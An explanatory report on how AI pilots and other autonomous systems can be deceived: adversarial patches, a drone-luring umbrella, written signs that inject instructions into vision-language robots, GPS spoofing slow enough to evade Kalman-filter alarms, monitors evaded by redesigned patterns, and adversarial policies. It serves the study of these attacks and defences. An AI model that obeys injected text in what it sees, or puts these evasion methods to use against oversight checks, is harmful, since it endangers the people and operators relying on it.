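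The results on real cars are less alarming than they look, for several reasons. The attackers knew everything about the detector, a design from 2018. Lower confidence makes the software miss a car only when it falls below the threshold for reporting one. Woo and Lee also credit their table of physical results to a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may be older than the publication date suggests.

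The most serious gap in the physical results is the lack of a comparison with an ordinary object of the same size, such as a random pattern, so they can't show how much the computation added. Woo and Lee did make this comparison in their computer tests. The computed roof patch cut average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and locating vehicles, from 56 to 6, but a random pattern already cut it to 20. Nearly three-quarters of the drop therefore came from covering the roof with something.

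Shrestha and colleagues compared computed decals with ordinary decals of the same size in all their tests. Against four object detectors, the computed decals never did more than 2.6 percentage points better, even though the team had designed them with full knowledge of one of the four. The team then stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from equivalent heights. The decals failed in all 21 usable pairs of photographs. A true success rate of 13 per cent would still produce 21 failures in a row about 5 per cent of the time, so the test does not rule out a rate that high. The team also warns against applying the result to full-size vehicles outdoors.

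### An umbrella that pulls a drone closer

Software that follows one object poses a different problem for the attacker, because an error in one frame changes where the aircraft goes and therefore what the camera sees next. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) exploited this in drones that follow a person automatically. The drone's software draws a box around the person and steers the drone to keep the box the same size. The researchers printed a pattern on an umbrella that made the software shrink the box to a small part of the umbrella. The software reacted as if the person were moving away and flew the drone closer.

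A person's apparent height is proportional to 1/d, where d is their distance from the camera. If the software draws a box around only a fraction r of that height, the drone restores the original box size by moving from d to r × d. At r = 0.5, a drone that should hold a distance of 12 metres settles at 6 metres. The team designed some patterns so that the box kept shrinking as the camera approached and resolved more detail. With these patterns, the drone never settles.

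Patterns designed with full knowledge of the tracking software brought the drone within 9 metres in every trial, but the trials started from 6 to 12 metres, so some met that standard before they began. An experimenter also carried the drone by hand, walking it forward until the box regained its original size. Under a stricter standard of half a metre, the patterns designed to keep shrinking the box succeeded every time against both trackers the team tried them on, while the simpler patterns never did.

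The flights against three commercial drones are more informative because the team knew nothing about their software. In ten flights, a DJI Mini 4 Pro that started 12 metres away came within 9 metres six times and within 6 metres three times, and never crashed. Of two lighter models, which follow from only about 2 metres, one crashed in six of its ten flights and the other in eight. Only one of the umbrellas worked on all three drones, and its pattern looked like a standing person.

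That detail makes it harder to distinguish an adversarial example from a decoy. Xie and colleagues found that patterns generally transferred poorly between trackers. Attacks on a known tracker had an average success rate of 54 per cent. On other trackers, the person-like patterns averaged 13 per cent and the more finely tuned ones 4 per cent. These figures average over strict and lenient definitions of success, so they understate the chance of some effect, but the ranking is clear. RAND's attack on small pictures transferred far better, but its conditions were easier, so it is probably a worse guide to how well attacks would transfer against an aircraft.

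The researchers also tried a simpler trick, printing ordinary photographs of the person on the umbrella. These scored 36 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the computed patterns, and did slightly better than the patterns against one of the four trackers. The computed patterns had a clearer advantage when both the person and the location were new, scoring 34 per cent compared with about 13 per cent for the photographs.

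Tracking attacks are more worrying for air combat than the patches that failed on parked or driving cars, because a small, steady error can lead an aircraft into danger without the software reporting a fault. But a fighter doesn't usually follow its opponent by keeping the box around it the same size in the image. A fighter with a working radar can measure distance directly, which would immediately show that the opponent wasn't really moving away.

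### Signs that software reads as orders

Some newer robots plan their actions with a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in words. The model turns both inputs into the same kind of internal data, so it can respond to words written on a wall much as it responds to words typed by its operator. An attacker can then use a legible sign to mislead the robot, without computing a gradient or making a strange pattern.

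*CHAI* (2025) used written signs to attack three such systems: one that chose an emergency landing place for a drone, one that drove a car and one that tracked objects from the air. In the most favourable case, the attacks succeeded 93 per cent of the time. The researchers also fooled a small robotic vehicle with printed signs. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), the attackers had no access to the model and did not know what its user had asked. They searched for the places in a scene where their text would have the most effect.

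Simple defences do well against these attacks in narrow tasks. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tried 20 written attacks on a robot that sorted objects. Warning the model in its instructions stopped 75 to 100 per cent of them, depending on the model. A separate verification step stopped 85 to 100 per cent, and blanking out all text in the picture before it reached the model stopped every one. Blanking suits a sorting robot, but it would remove information that a drone needs if it has to obey a closed-runway sign. *CHAI* argues that such filters work only in highly constrained settings.

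An enemy cannot give written instructions to an AI pilot whose policy receives only positions and speeds. This would become a danger if an air force added a vision-language model above the policy, for example to interpret a scene on the ground and choose a target.

### Plain deception

Armies deceived cameras and observers long before anyone used gradients to fool a neural network. These older methods require no knowledge of the network, and they often look crude. In 2023, satellite pictures showed Russian bombers parked with car tyres laid across their wings. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in September 2024 that the tyres were meant to confuse software that compares new images with stored images of an aircraft. Tyres break up the outline and smooth surface that such software may rely on. It is not publicly known how often they have saved a bomber.

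Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, describes a test from a DARPA project in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent six days teaching a detector to recognise marines as they walked about. On the seventh day they asked eight marines to approach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a small fir tree.

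The marines' success is an anecdote, not a controlled trial, but it fits Roper's argument better than any printed patch does. The detector had learned what a walking marine looks like, and the marines evaded it by not looking like one. A human guard would have been suspicious of a box with giggling coming from inside. Retraining the detector on somersaults and boxes would fix those two tricks, but the marines could still think of others.

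Decoys exploit the opposite error, in which the software reports a target that isn't there. An inflatable or wooden aircraft can fool a detector that is working correctly, because the detector recognises aircraft by their shape and the decoy has that shape. Training the image model better may not help, in which case the AI-piloted aircraft needs another measurement, such as heat or movement, to tell a decoy from a real target.

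*The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field*, by Chen of the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment, gives a rough idea of how much concealment could help. Chen used a commercial wargame in which uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft looked for an airfield that F-35s were to bomb. In the undisturbed game, the aircraft found the airfield in a second and the attack succeeded in 6 minutes. When Chen reduced the reconnaissance aircraft's ability to identify the target, they had to fly to within about 3 nautical miles of it, where air defences shot them down. After 31 minutes, the attackers had lost four aircraft and given up.

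The game didn't test an adversarial example. Chen assumed that one would multiply the target's recognisability by a random number between 0.1 and 0.9, and good camouflage netting with the same assumed effect would have produced the same defeat. The game does show how an aircraft that can't recognise something from a distance may have to take a fatal risk to look more closely. Tyres could make a target hard to recognise just as a computed pattern could.

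### Training a model on attacks

The most direct defence is to attack the model while it learns. In adversarial training, engineers choose the weights θ so as to solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

Here f is the model, x is a picture, y is the correct label, and L is a penalty that grows as the answer gets worse. The inner step finds the most damaging change δ that alters no value in the picture by more than ε, and the outer step adjusts the model to label the altered picture correctly. In the earlier example, the model would learn to stop relying on thousands of faint clues that an attacker can push in the same direction.

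The method only partly works. Researchers compare such models on the same kind of small pictures that RAND used, and allow the attacker to change each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. Bartoldson and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), raised the best accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks to about 74 per cent, with about 94 per cent on unaltered pictures. RAND's undefended network, by comparison, fell to 8 per cent. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that accuracy under attack would level off near 90 per cent with further scaling, and that people would do no better, because some attacks change what the picture appears to show.

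An attacker who knew the best of these models could still make it give wrong answers about a quarter of the time, even though it had been trained extensively. Few military projects could match that training, because pictures of enemy aircraft are scarce. The limit ε matters more for an AI pilot, because it means the benchmark doesn't cover patches, which change a few pixels completely, or decoys, which change the scene itself. Engineers can also train a model against patches, but they have to guess the patches' size and position.

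RAND tried two defences that needed fewer resources, but both had drawbacks. The first was to keep several models in reserve and switch if the enemy stole the current one. Splitting the training pictures three ways made each model weaker, and an uninformed attacker could then reduce accuracy to between 10 and 12 per cent instead of 18. The second was to scramble the pixels before they reached the network, which made attacks much less effective but also cut the network's accuracy by 20 per cent. RAND preferred to examine each image at several sizes with separate models, since a patch that works at one scale will probably fail at another.

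Attackers can also design around an alarm for suspicious behaviour. Xie and colleagues tested a monitor that checks whether a tracked object moves like a pedestrian. It caught 61 per cent of the original umbrella attacks, but under 3 per cent after they redesigned the pattern to evade it. A second monitor, which also checked body pose, still caught 52 per cent of the redesigned attacks, but it raised the alarm for 66 per cent of ordinary umbrellas.

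### A guarantee, and how little it covers

Randomised smoothing offers a proof of robustness, which none of these defences can. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds strong random noise to each, classifies them all, and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

Let the noise in every pixel have standard deviation σ, and suppose the software answers "fighter" for a share p of the noisy copies. An attacker now shifts the picture by a total length R, found by squaring all the changes, adding them up and taking the square root. The worst case for the defender is a classifier whose boundary is a flat wall at right angles to the attacker's shift. Only the noise along that direction then matters. If the wall stands at distance t, the noise stays on the "fighter" side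 with probability Φ(t/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. That probability is p, so

t = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The shift moves the picture a distance R towards the wall, and the share of "fighter" answers falls to Φ((t − R)/σ). It stays above one half as long as R is smaller than t. The answer therefore cannot change for any shift shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the guaranteed radius is about 1.16. The guarantee holds against every attack within that radius, including those not yet invented, but the radius is very small. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If a patch changes 1 per cent of them, about 1,505, by 0.5 each, the length of the change is 0.5 × √1,505, or about 19, which is about 17 times the guaranteed radius. Guaranteeing the answer against this patch at the same p would take noise with a standard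 deviation above 8. Brightness runs only from 0 to 1, so that much noise would make any picture unrecognisable.

A radius of 1.16 allows each value to change by 0.003, less than one brightness level, if the change is spread evenly over the whole picture. The method also reduces accuracy. On a standard set of photographs in a thousand categories, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 49 per cent of pictures at a radius of 0.5. The method has to classify each frame many times, which is a burden for the onboard computer of an aircraft that has to act within seconds.

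Other researchers have built guarantees specifically for patches, generally by relying on the fact that a patch can spoil only a limited part of the picture. These guarantees fit printed patterns much better, but they don't cover a wooden decoy aeroplane, because it doesn't spoil any part of the picture.

### Asking a second sensor

A printed pattern that hides a vehicle from a camera does not change its radar echo. This is the argument for sensor fusion, which combines data from different sensors. Zhang and colleagues considered it one of the strongest protections available, but they did not test it against attacks. Their evidence was a failure in March 2018, when an experimental Uber car in Arizona struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night.

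The car carried cameras, radar and a laser scanner. In the 5.6 seconds before the collision, its software reclassified her at least six times, and each change erased the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Zhang and colleagues judged that a simple majority vote would not have saved her, because two of the three sensor systems had failed. They recommended software that keeps one continuous record of each object and adds evidence to it even when the label changes. Nobody was attacking the car, so the crash shows that sensors can fail together by accident but is only weak evidence of what an enemy could cause.

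Combining sensors greatly reduces missed targets if the sensors fail independently. If each of three sensors misses a target 10 per cent of the time, all three miss it once in a thousand. An enemy will look for a case in which they fail together. Cao and colleagues found one for cars in *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR* (2021). They designed a single solid object that neither a camera nor a laser scanner reported as an obstacle.

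The rule for combining the sensors also determines which deception is easier. If the aircraft acts only when radar and infrared agree, an enemy can hide by defeating either one, but if it acts when either detects a target, a decoy needs to fool only one. An armed aircraft might reasonably require both sensors to agree before it fires but evade on a warning from one, though an enemy could then repeatedly make it evade threats that don't exist.

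### Infrared and radar at fighting range

Printed patterns carry over worst to air combat. At 10 kilometres, each pixel of a hypothetical sensor with 640 pixels across a 3-degree view would cover about 0.8 metres, so a two-metre decal on an enemy fighter would be two or three pixels wide. The simulated decals of Shrestha and colleagues were also two metres wide, and they were already losing their effect at a typical height, where they were about 36 pixels across. The fighter's decal would reach only 24 pixels at 1 kilometre. Two aircraft approaching each other at 300 metres a second each would close from 10 kilometres to 1 in 15 seconds, so the pattern would have very little time to work.

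Colour also has little effect on an infrared sensor. The sensor records heat from the engines and from skin warmed by the air, and paint affects the image only by changing how the surface emits or reflects heat. To create a computed pattern in infrared, an enemy would need to control temperature or emission across a fast-moving aircraft. Flares and other hot decoys are much easier to use, and they are harder to identify by shape at long range, where a target may be only a few pixels. However, a flare slows down quickly after release, so software that tracks an object over several seconds can detect that it is no longer moving like an aircraft.

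FlyTrap's idea of distorting the distance estimate may work better against infrared sensors than its umbrella would. An infrared search-and-track sensor measures direction but not distance. If the software estimates distance from brightness, which falls roughly with the square of the distance, a target that shows a quarter of the expected heat will seem twice as far away as it is. A pilot can cause some of that error just by throttling back. Radar, a laser rangefinder or a second aircraft looking from another angle could correct it. It is unclear from the 27 infrared intercepts of a T-38 reported in 2026 how the AI pilot would have performed without such a correction.

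RAND's team tested a model on radar images of ground vehicles, in which metal reflectors show up as bright spots. Simulated reflectors placed on the vehicles cut the model's average precision from 57 to 32, while reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining the model on images with reflectors brought its average precision back to 56. A fighter's radar usually gives its software each target's direction, range and speed rather than a detailed picture, so there is less image for a pattern to corrupt, and the enemy is more likely to transmit false echoes.

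Retraining solved the reflector problem because the team knew about it and had time to respond. An AI pilot that meets a new decoy with no human in the loop has to rely on what it learned before take-off, and it may get only one look at the aircraft it is chasing.

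## Can false or jammed signals mislead it?

An enemy can use a radio transmitter to affect an aircraft from many kilometres away, at night and through cloud, whereas fooling a camera requires putting something where the camera will see it. Such signals can interfere with satellite navigation such as GPS, with radar, and with the data links that bring orders and reports from other aircraft. Jamming blocks information the AI pilot uses to estimate its situation, while spoofing feeds it false information.

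| Signal | Effect of jamming on the estimate | Effect of spoofing on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | The aircraft gets no new position fixes, so its position becomes less certain | The aircraft calculates a precise position that is wrong |
| Radar | The radar may find the direction of the interference but not the distance to the target | The radar shows targets that don't exist, or real ones in the wrong place |
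| Data link | Orders and reports stop arriving | The aircraft accepts a false order or report |

Software can usually detect jamming, because the receiver stops producing fixes or its noise level jumps. But if the policy receives a position without any measure of its uncertainty, it will steer by a poor estimate as it would by a good one. Spoofing is more dangerous because the position is wrong while the reported uncertainty stays small.

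A wrong position does more harm in some tasks than in others. In a dogfight, an AI pilot needs to know where its opponent is relative to its own aircraft. Its sensors can measure that, so an error of a kilometre in its own map position hardly matters. The same error could take the aircraft across a border or into a hill, or make it search the wrong part of the sky for a target that another aircraft reported.

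Satellite navigation signals are easy to jam because the satellites are so far away, and a signal's strength falls with the square of distance. A navigation satellite orbits at about 20,000 kilometres, so the signal from an equally powerful jammer 20 kilometres from the aircraft would arrive (20,000/20)², or a million, times stronger. Encryption makes military signals very hard to forge, but it doesn't stop an enemy from jamming them.

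### Inertial navigation as the fallback

Inertial navigation needs no outside signal, so an enemy can't jam or spoof it by radio. Accelerometers measure the aircraft's acceleration and gyroscopes measure its rotation. Starting from a known position, a computer adds up the accelerations to get velocity, then adds up the velocities to get position. Small errors accumulate in both steps. If an accelerometer is wrong by a constant amount b, the position error after a time t is

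error = ½bt².

With b = 0.001 m/s², about a ten-thousandth of gravity, the error is ½ × 0.001 × 600², or 180 metres, after ten minutes and 720 metres after twenty. The formula holds only for short flights. Over longer ones, the computer's correction for the changing direction of gravity limits this error, though gyroscope errors continue to build up.

An error of 180 metres is tolerable for an aircraft flying home but too large for one that has to hit a particular building. Small drones have cheaper sensors, which drift faster. In *A Safety Constrained Control Framework for UAVs in GPS Denied Environment*, Wan, Kim and colleagues treat that drift as a danger in its own right. In their design, a spoofing detector switches the drone to an emergency mode, and the drone replans its path to keep the drift within tolerable limits.

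### Why a consistent falsehood can pass the check

Most aircraft blend GPS with inertial navigation, often through a Kalman filter, a program that weights each measurement by its expected reliability. The filter predicts where the aircraft should be, compares the next GPS fix with that prediction, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the fix. The difference between the fix z and the prediction x̂ is called the innovation:

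ν = z − x̂.

The filter can raise an alarm when ν²/S exceeds a set limit, where S is the variance that ordinary errors would give ν.

Suppose that ordinary errors give ν a standard deviation of 5 metres and that the alarm sounds at 15 metres. A false fix a kilometre away sets it off at once. But suppose the false position moves away from the true one by only d = 0.5 metres at each update, and the filter corrects a fraction K = 0.2 of the difference each time. In this simplified filter, the average innovation stops growing when each correction matches each new step:

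Kν = d, so ν = d/K = 2.5 metres.

That is only half the ordinary scatter. About six fixes in a thousand would set off the alarm, compared with three in a thousand when the signals are genuine. Even so, with one update a second, the estimate would be about 300 metres wrong after ten minutes.

A better inertial unit makes this harder for the attacker, because the filter can weight its predictions more heavily and correct them less. With K = 0.02, the same false drift would push the average innovation past 15 metres in under a minute. Todd Humphreys, who directed the Radionavigation Laboratory at the University of Texas, suggested to a U.S. House subcommittee in 2012 that an attacker might get only roughly a fifth as much false acceleration past the check on a larger aircraft as on a small drone. This protection works only if the designers built the system to check for suspicious accelerations.

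The filter also uses GPS to estimate the steady errors of the inertial sensors. A false position that builds up slowly can corrupt those corrections, and Humphreys warned that both autopilots and human pilots might fail to notice. If the aircraft later rejects GPS, its inertial navigation starts from the wrong place and may apply the wrong corrections. Many receivers also compare the satellite signals and discard any that disagrees with the rest. This catches a faulty satellite but not a good spoofer, which imitates all the satellites consistently.

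Software can do better by considering many small discrepancies together. Averaging n independent discrepancies reduces their random scatter by a factor of √n. In the example, the steady 2.5-metre discrepancy would reach three standard deviations after 36 fixes, when the false position is only 18 metres from the true one. Real errors often persist from one second to the next, so averaging removes them more slowly. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) describes an earlier method of this kind that needed 15 seconds to detect a false drift of 5 metres a second. By then the error would be 75 metres, which is unacceptable for a self-driving car but may be harmless to an aircraft at high altitude. Simpler monitors test each measurement against a threshold, and *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) concludes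 that they can miss slow falsification. *UAVs Path Deviation Attacks* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about Kalman-filter checks.

Averaging also fails if an attack produces the same pattern as a natural effect. In *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, Bhatti and Humphreys describe an experiment they ran on a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean in June 2013, at the invitation of those on board. They used false GPS signals to make the yacht appear to drift slowly sideways, as if in an ocean current. The captain corrected for the apparent drift and so steered the yacht off course.

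The researchers later ran their own detector on the recorded data. It did not recognise the slow attack before the ship was 200 metres out of position. In the next stage of the attack, the false drift was four times faster, and the detector caught it before the error reached 700 metres in four of five runs. The runs differed only in the timing of the checks.

It would be harder to hide a false GPS drift from a fighter jet in this way. A ship estimates its movement from its speed through the water, so a false drift can pass for the effect of a current. A jet's inertial unit measures the accelerations that wind causes, so its position estimate already includes the effect of wind. The attacker therefore has to keep the false drift within the errors of the inertial sensors, which are small in a good unit.

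### Terrain, stars and cameras

Position fixes from terrain, stars or cameras limit how far false or jammed signals can put an aircraft off course, because the errors in these fixes do not keep growing with time. If an aircraft can locate itself to within 50 metres by matching the ground below to a stored map, a false GPS position can't drift much more than 50 metres from the true one without contradicting the map, however slowly it drifts. The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* reports that a recent version of Russia's Geran attack drone compares camera images of the ground with stored pictures to stay on its route without satellites.

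A camera has little to match over open sea, and cloud can hide both the ground and the stars. Navigating by the stars also requires an accurate clock, which is often set by GPS. Bhatti and Humphreys calculate that a clock error of five seconds shifts a ship's calculated longitude by 0.02 degrees, which is more than 2 kilometres at the equator. A false GPS time could therefore corrupt the star fix meant to check GPS, unless the aircraft carries its own clock.

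### Iran's claim and the Texas test

Iran says it used spoofing to capture an RQ-170, a stealthy American surveillance drone that it acquired in December 2011 with only minor damage. An Iranian engineer gave his account in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) relates his claim that Iran jammed the link to the drone's operators, which put the drone on autopilot, and then gave it false coordinates that made it land in Iran.

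US officials blamed a malfunction, and a senior official told Fox News that the Iranian claim was "ludicrous". But The Christian Science Monitor noted that officials could not explain how Iran had got the drone intact. Shepard and colleagues called the Iranian claims "highly questionable" because a military drone should navigate by encrypted signals. But they also passed on a conjecture that, if the designers had let the drone fall back on civilian GPS, Iran might have jammed the military signals and forged the civilian ones. The drone's condition doesn't settle the matter, since a malfunctioning aircraft can also come down largely intact.

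Shepard and colleagues tested how hard it was to spoof a drone that used civilian GPS. On 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, they sent false signals to a ten-pound helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The drone was hovering about 60 feet above the ground when the signals, sent from a hilltop about 600 metres away, made it register a climb that wasn't happening. It descended to compensate, and according to Humphreys a human safety pilot took over at about 10 feet to prevent a crash.

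The drone measured its height only with an altimeter and ignored GPS height. But its filter used GPS velocity to predict height between altimeter readings, so the false upward velocity still affected the height estimate. An engineer who checked only which sensor measured height would have missed this vulnerability.

Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) describes the target as an unprotected drone in ideal conditions. AUVSI, the drone industry's association, similarly argued in a statement to the House subcommittee that a low, hovering drone with few safeguards was a much easier target than an aircraft in real conditions.

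Shepard and colleagues said that crashing a drone was not difficult but controlling it precisely was. To control a drone, a spoofer has to know its true position at every moment, predict how its autopilot will respond, and estimate the path it is trying to follow. An AI pilot that manoeuvres unpredictably may be hard to steer this way, but not necessarily hard to crash.

A recent simulation with an F-16 model suggests that whether false GPS signals crash a jet or only misdirect it depends on where its autopilot gets its heading. In *Analyzing the Effects of Detected GNSS Spoofing Patterns on an Aircraft*, Romano, Lo and colleagues (2026) based their false tracks on patterns that have appeared around the world, most commonly circles. In the circle and polygon tests they reported, the jet crashed only when its autopilot took its heading from the false GPS data. With an independent source of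 heading, it could still be misdirected but did not crash.

For one circle, the time to crash ranged from 56 to 207 seconds, depending on where the false position was. Those times are not predictions for a real F-16, because the model had no sensor fusion or cross-checks and the researchers had enlarged the circles and raised their speed to suit a jet. But the result shows why designers need to trace every quantity that depends on GPS.

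### The evidence from Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine jam and spoof each other's weapons on a scale that no test can match. Most of the published success rates come from the people doing the jamming. *More than 50% of enemy aerial targets are jammed by EW systems* reports a claim by Maksym Skoretskyi, head of electronic warfare for Ukraine's Ground Forces, that electronic warfare neutralises more than half of Russian aerial targets. *Scutul electronic al Ucrainei, pus la încercare de noile tehnologii rusești* (Dima, 2026) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, said jamming had diverted about 40 per cent of the drones attacking Kyiv in early autumn 2026.

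Claimed success rates for jamming radio-controlled drones are higher. In Mint's *The silent electronic battleground shaping the future of warfare*, a Ukrainian officer says that jamming suppresses 70 to 95 per cent of the drones detected in his team's sector. The manufacturer Phantom Defense says its systems neutralised about 7,500 of more than 11,500 drones in a year, or 65 per cent, and that video intercepted from the drones confirmed the results. This is better evidence than a percentage alone, but it comes from the company that sells the equipment.

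These rates can't be compared directly, because losing a control link is different from losing satellite navigation. Mint adds that Ukraine will not say how often electronic warfare, rather than a failure in flight, brings down missiles and drones. The success rate also depends on whether decoys are counted, because diverting one raises the rate without stopping a warhead. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counts 5,131 launches in December 2025, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the other 40 per cent were decoys.

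Independent analysts agree the effect is large but do not confirm the Ukrainian percentages. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones "lost" due to EW increased to 45%* relays a late 2024 assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. A "lost" drone is one that did not reach its target, and the institute described the losses as "reportedly" due to electronic warfare, according to Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2024).

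RUSI, a British defence research institute, found that electronic warfare plays a significant role against weapons that combine satellite and inertial navigation, particularly GMLRS guided rockets near the front, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. An AI pilot that falls back on inertial navigation may therefore not stay accurate enough for a strike. The 10 per cent in the article's title reflects the combined effect of Russian defences, not the effect of jamming alone.

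Success rates also change quickly. In July 2025, Trench Art (2025) reported that extra satellite receivers had made newer Shahed drones resistant to jamming. A representative of Night Watch, a Ukrainian jamming unit, said Ukraine was losing the fight against them. That December, Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025) reported that spoofing was tricking some Shaheds into landing. According to Mint, Russia also adopted antennas that detect where jamming comes from and counter it. As Ukraine improved its jamming, Russia raised the number from 4 to 8, then 16 and 32.

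Dima reports that Russia then switched to live radio control, which gave Ukraine a new signal to attack. Beskrestnov says that when Ukraine jams that signal too, the drones can lose their direction and keep flying over Kyiv and the surrounding area.

### False targets on radar

A radar sends out a pulse and measures how long the echo takes to return. The distance is

R = ct/2,

where c is the speed of light and t is the delay. An enemy transmitter that returns a copy of the pulse one microsecond after the real echo therefore creates a false target 150 metres farther away. The radar also measures how fast a target is approaching from the change in the echo's frequency. If the frequency indicates 300 metres a second, the distance should shrink by 300 metres every second. Software can check that the two agree, which exposes simple false targets but not those whose maker has matched both measurements.

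Direction is harder to forge because false echoes from a single transmitter generally arrive from that transmitter's direction, and so appear along one line. A second aircraft elsewhere would see them along a different line, and comparing the two views would reveal the inconsistency. Two aircraft can also locate a noise jammer by finding where their bearings to it cross. Both methods require the aircraft to exchange data, so jamming the data link as well would deprive a solo AI pilot of this help.

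A physical decoy passes these tests because it is a real object in a real place. Mint describes pods that aircraft and ships tow to attract missiles, which imitate the electronic signature of the craft towing them. Exposing such a pod takes a different kind of sensor, as it does with decoys that fool a camera.

### What a person would notice, and what software would notice sooner

False signals deceived people long before there were AI pilots. Britain and Germany jammed and spoofed each other's aerial navigation signals in the Second World War. People are most likely to notice a false signal when they can see evidence that didn't come through the affected instrument. The safety pilot at White Sands could see the helicopter falling, and a pilot in a cockpit may notice a coastline in the wrong place.

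However, people sometimes trust their instruments over what they see. Bhatti and Humphreys describe how the cruise ship Royal Majesty's GPS antenna cable came loose on a voyage from Bermuda to Boston in 1995. The crew did not realise that the ship was navigating by compass and speed alone, and it drifted 31 kilometres off course. They misidentified one buoy and ignored the absence of another. They kept trusting the display even when a lookout reported blue and white water ahead, and the ship ran aground minutes later.

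A remote operator may be even less likely to notice. Humphreys showed the House subcommittee an animation in which a "ghost" drone followed the planned route while the real one left it. If the operator's map uses the position the aircraft reports, it will show the drone still on the planned route.

Software is better than people at finding small discrepancies that build up over time, because it can compare every measurement without getting tired. A learned policy offers another check, because reinforcement learning often trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate the policy's future reward. In *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, Panda and Guo (2025) looked for sudden changes in these estimates while false signals slowly diverted a drone. Their method was more accurate than conventional spoofing detectors and raised fewer false alarms.

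This kind of drift can be dangerous. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) models gradual spoofing that makes an obstacle seem farther away, so the drone does less to avoid it. Both studies concern drones avoiding collisions. In air combat, expected reward can change sharply whenever an opponent turns, so watching the critic would probably produce more false alarms.

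Even when software detects interference, an enemy can exploit the aircraft's response if it is predictable. The Kyiv Independent reports that some Russian drones turn back towards the last place where they had a stable signal when jamming begins. A Ukrainian officer with the call sign Secret said that his units switch the jamming on until the drone turns back, then off until it comes forward again. They can repeat this until the drone runs out of fuel.

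The drone behaves as designed and receives no false position. A person watching would probably recognise the trick after a few turns. Software could detect it too if it had a record of the drone's earlier turns and a rule for breaking the pattern.

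## Can an opponent learn to beat its tactics?

The Ukrainian units that repeatedly made Russian drones turn back exploited a predictable behavior in the drones' software. An AI pilot's policy may contain similar behaviors that nobody designed or has noticed. An enemy could look for them by training an adversarial policy, which learns to beat one particular policy.

### Why an unbeaten policy can still lose badly

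Reinforcement learning raises a policy's average score against the opponents it meets in training. If those opponents all play rock in rock-paper-scissors, the policy learns to play paper every time, and a new opponent can then beat it every round by playing scissors.

Developers often try to avoid this with self-play, in which a policy trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. But a rock-paper-scissors policy that keeps learning to beat its latest copy goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but none is harder to beat than the first. *SUB-PLAY* (2024), a study of attacks on teams of learning agents, attributes adversarial policies to self-play. That seems too narrow, since a policy trained only against scripted opponents can also be vulnerable to them.

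Exploitability measures how bad the problem is. It is the value of the game minus the policy's payoff against its best opponent:

exploitability(π) = v − min over σ of u(π, σ).

Here u(π, σ) is the average payoff of policy π against opponent σ, and v is the payoff that perfect play would guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is zero. Suppose a player chooses rock 40 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 30 per cent each. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so the player's average payoff is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 per round. No opponent can do better, so the player's exploitability is 0.1. A player who always chooses paper has an exploitability of 1. Both players would average zero against an opponent who chose at random, so a test against random opponents would not reveal the difference in exploitability.

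Subtracting v matters in air combat because an AI pilot in a slower aircraft with fewer missiles may lose even if it flies perfectly. Exploitability measures only the losses that better tactics could have avoided.

Calculating a policy's exploitability exactly means checking every way the game could go, which is impossible for anything as large as Go. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead trained an opponent to beat the policy and measured how well it did. The result is a lower limit on exploitability. A successful attack proves that the policy can be exploited, but if the attack fails, a better opponent might still beat the policy.

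### Opponents that won by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked policies that controlled simulated two-legged robots. In one game, a blocker tries to stop a runner from reaching a finish line. The runner's policy had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. The researchers froze it and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. They could observe the runner's actions in as many games as they liked but could not see inside its network.

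The new blocker stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. The new blocker won 86 per cent of the games, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker.

To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by replacing its real position with a fixed, typical one. The runner then won 99 per cent of its games against the blocker on the ground. Hiding a normal blocker had the opposite effect, raising the blocker's share of wins from 47 to 78 per cent. The adversarial policy therefore won because the runner could see it. Strange behaviour alone was not enough, because blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1 per cent of the time.

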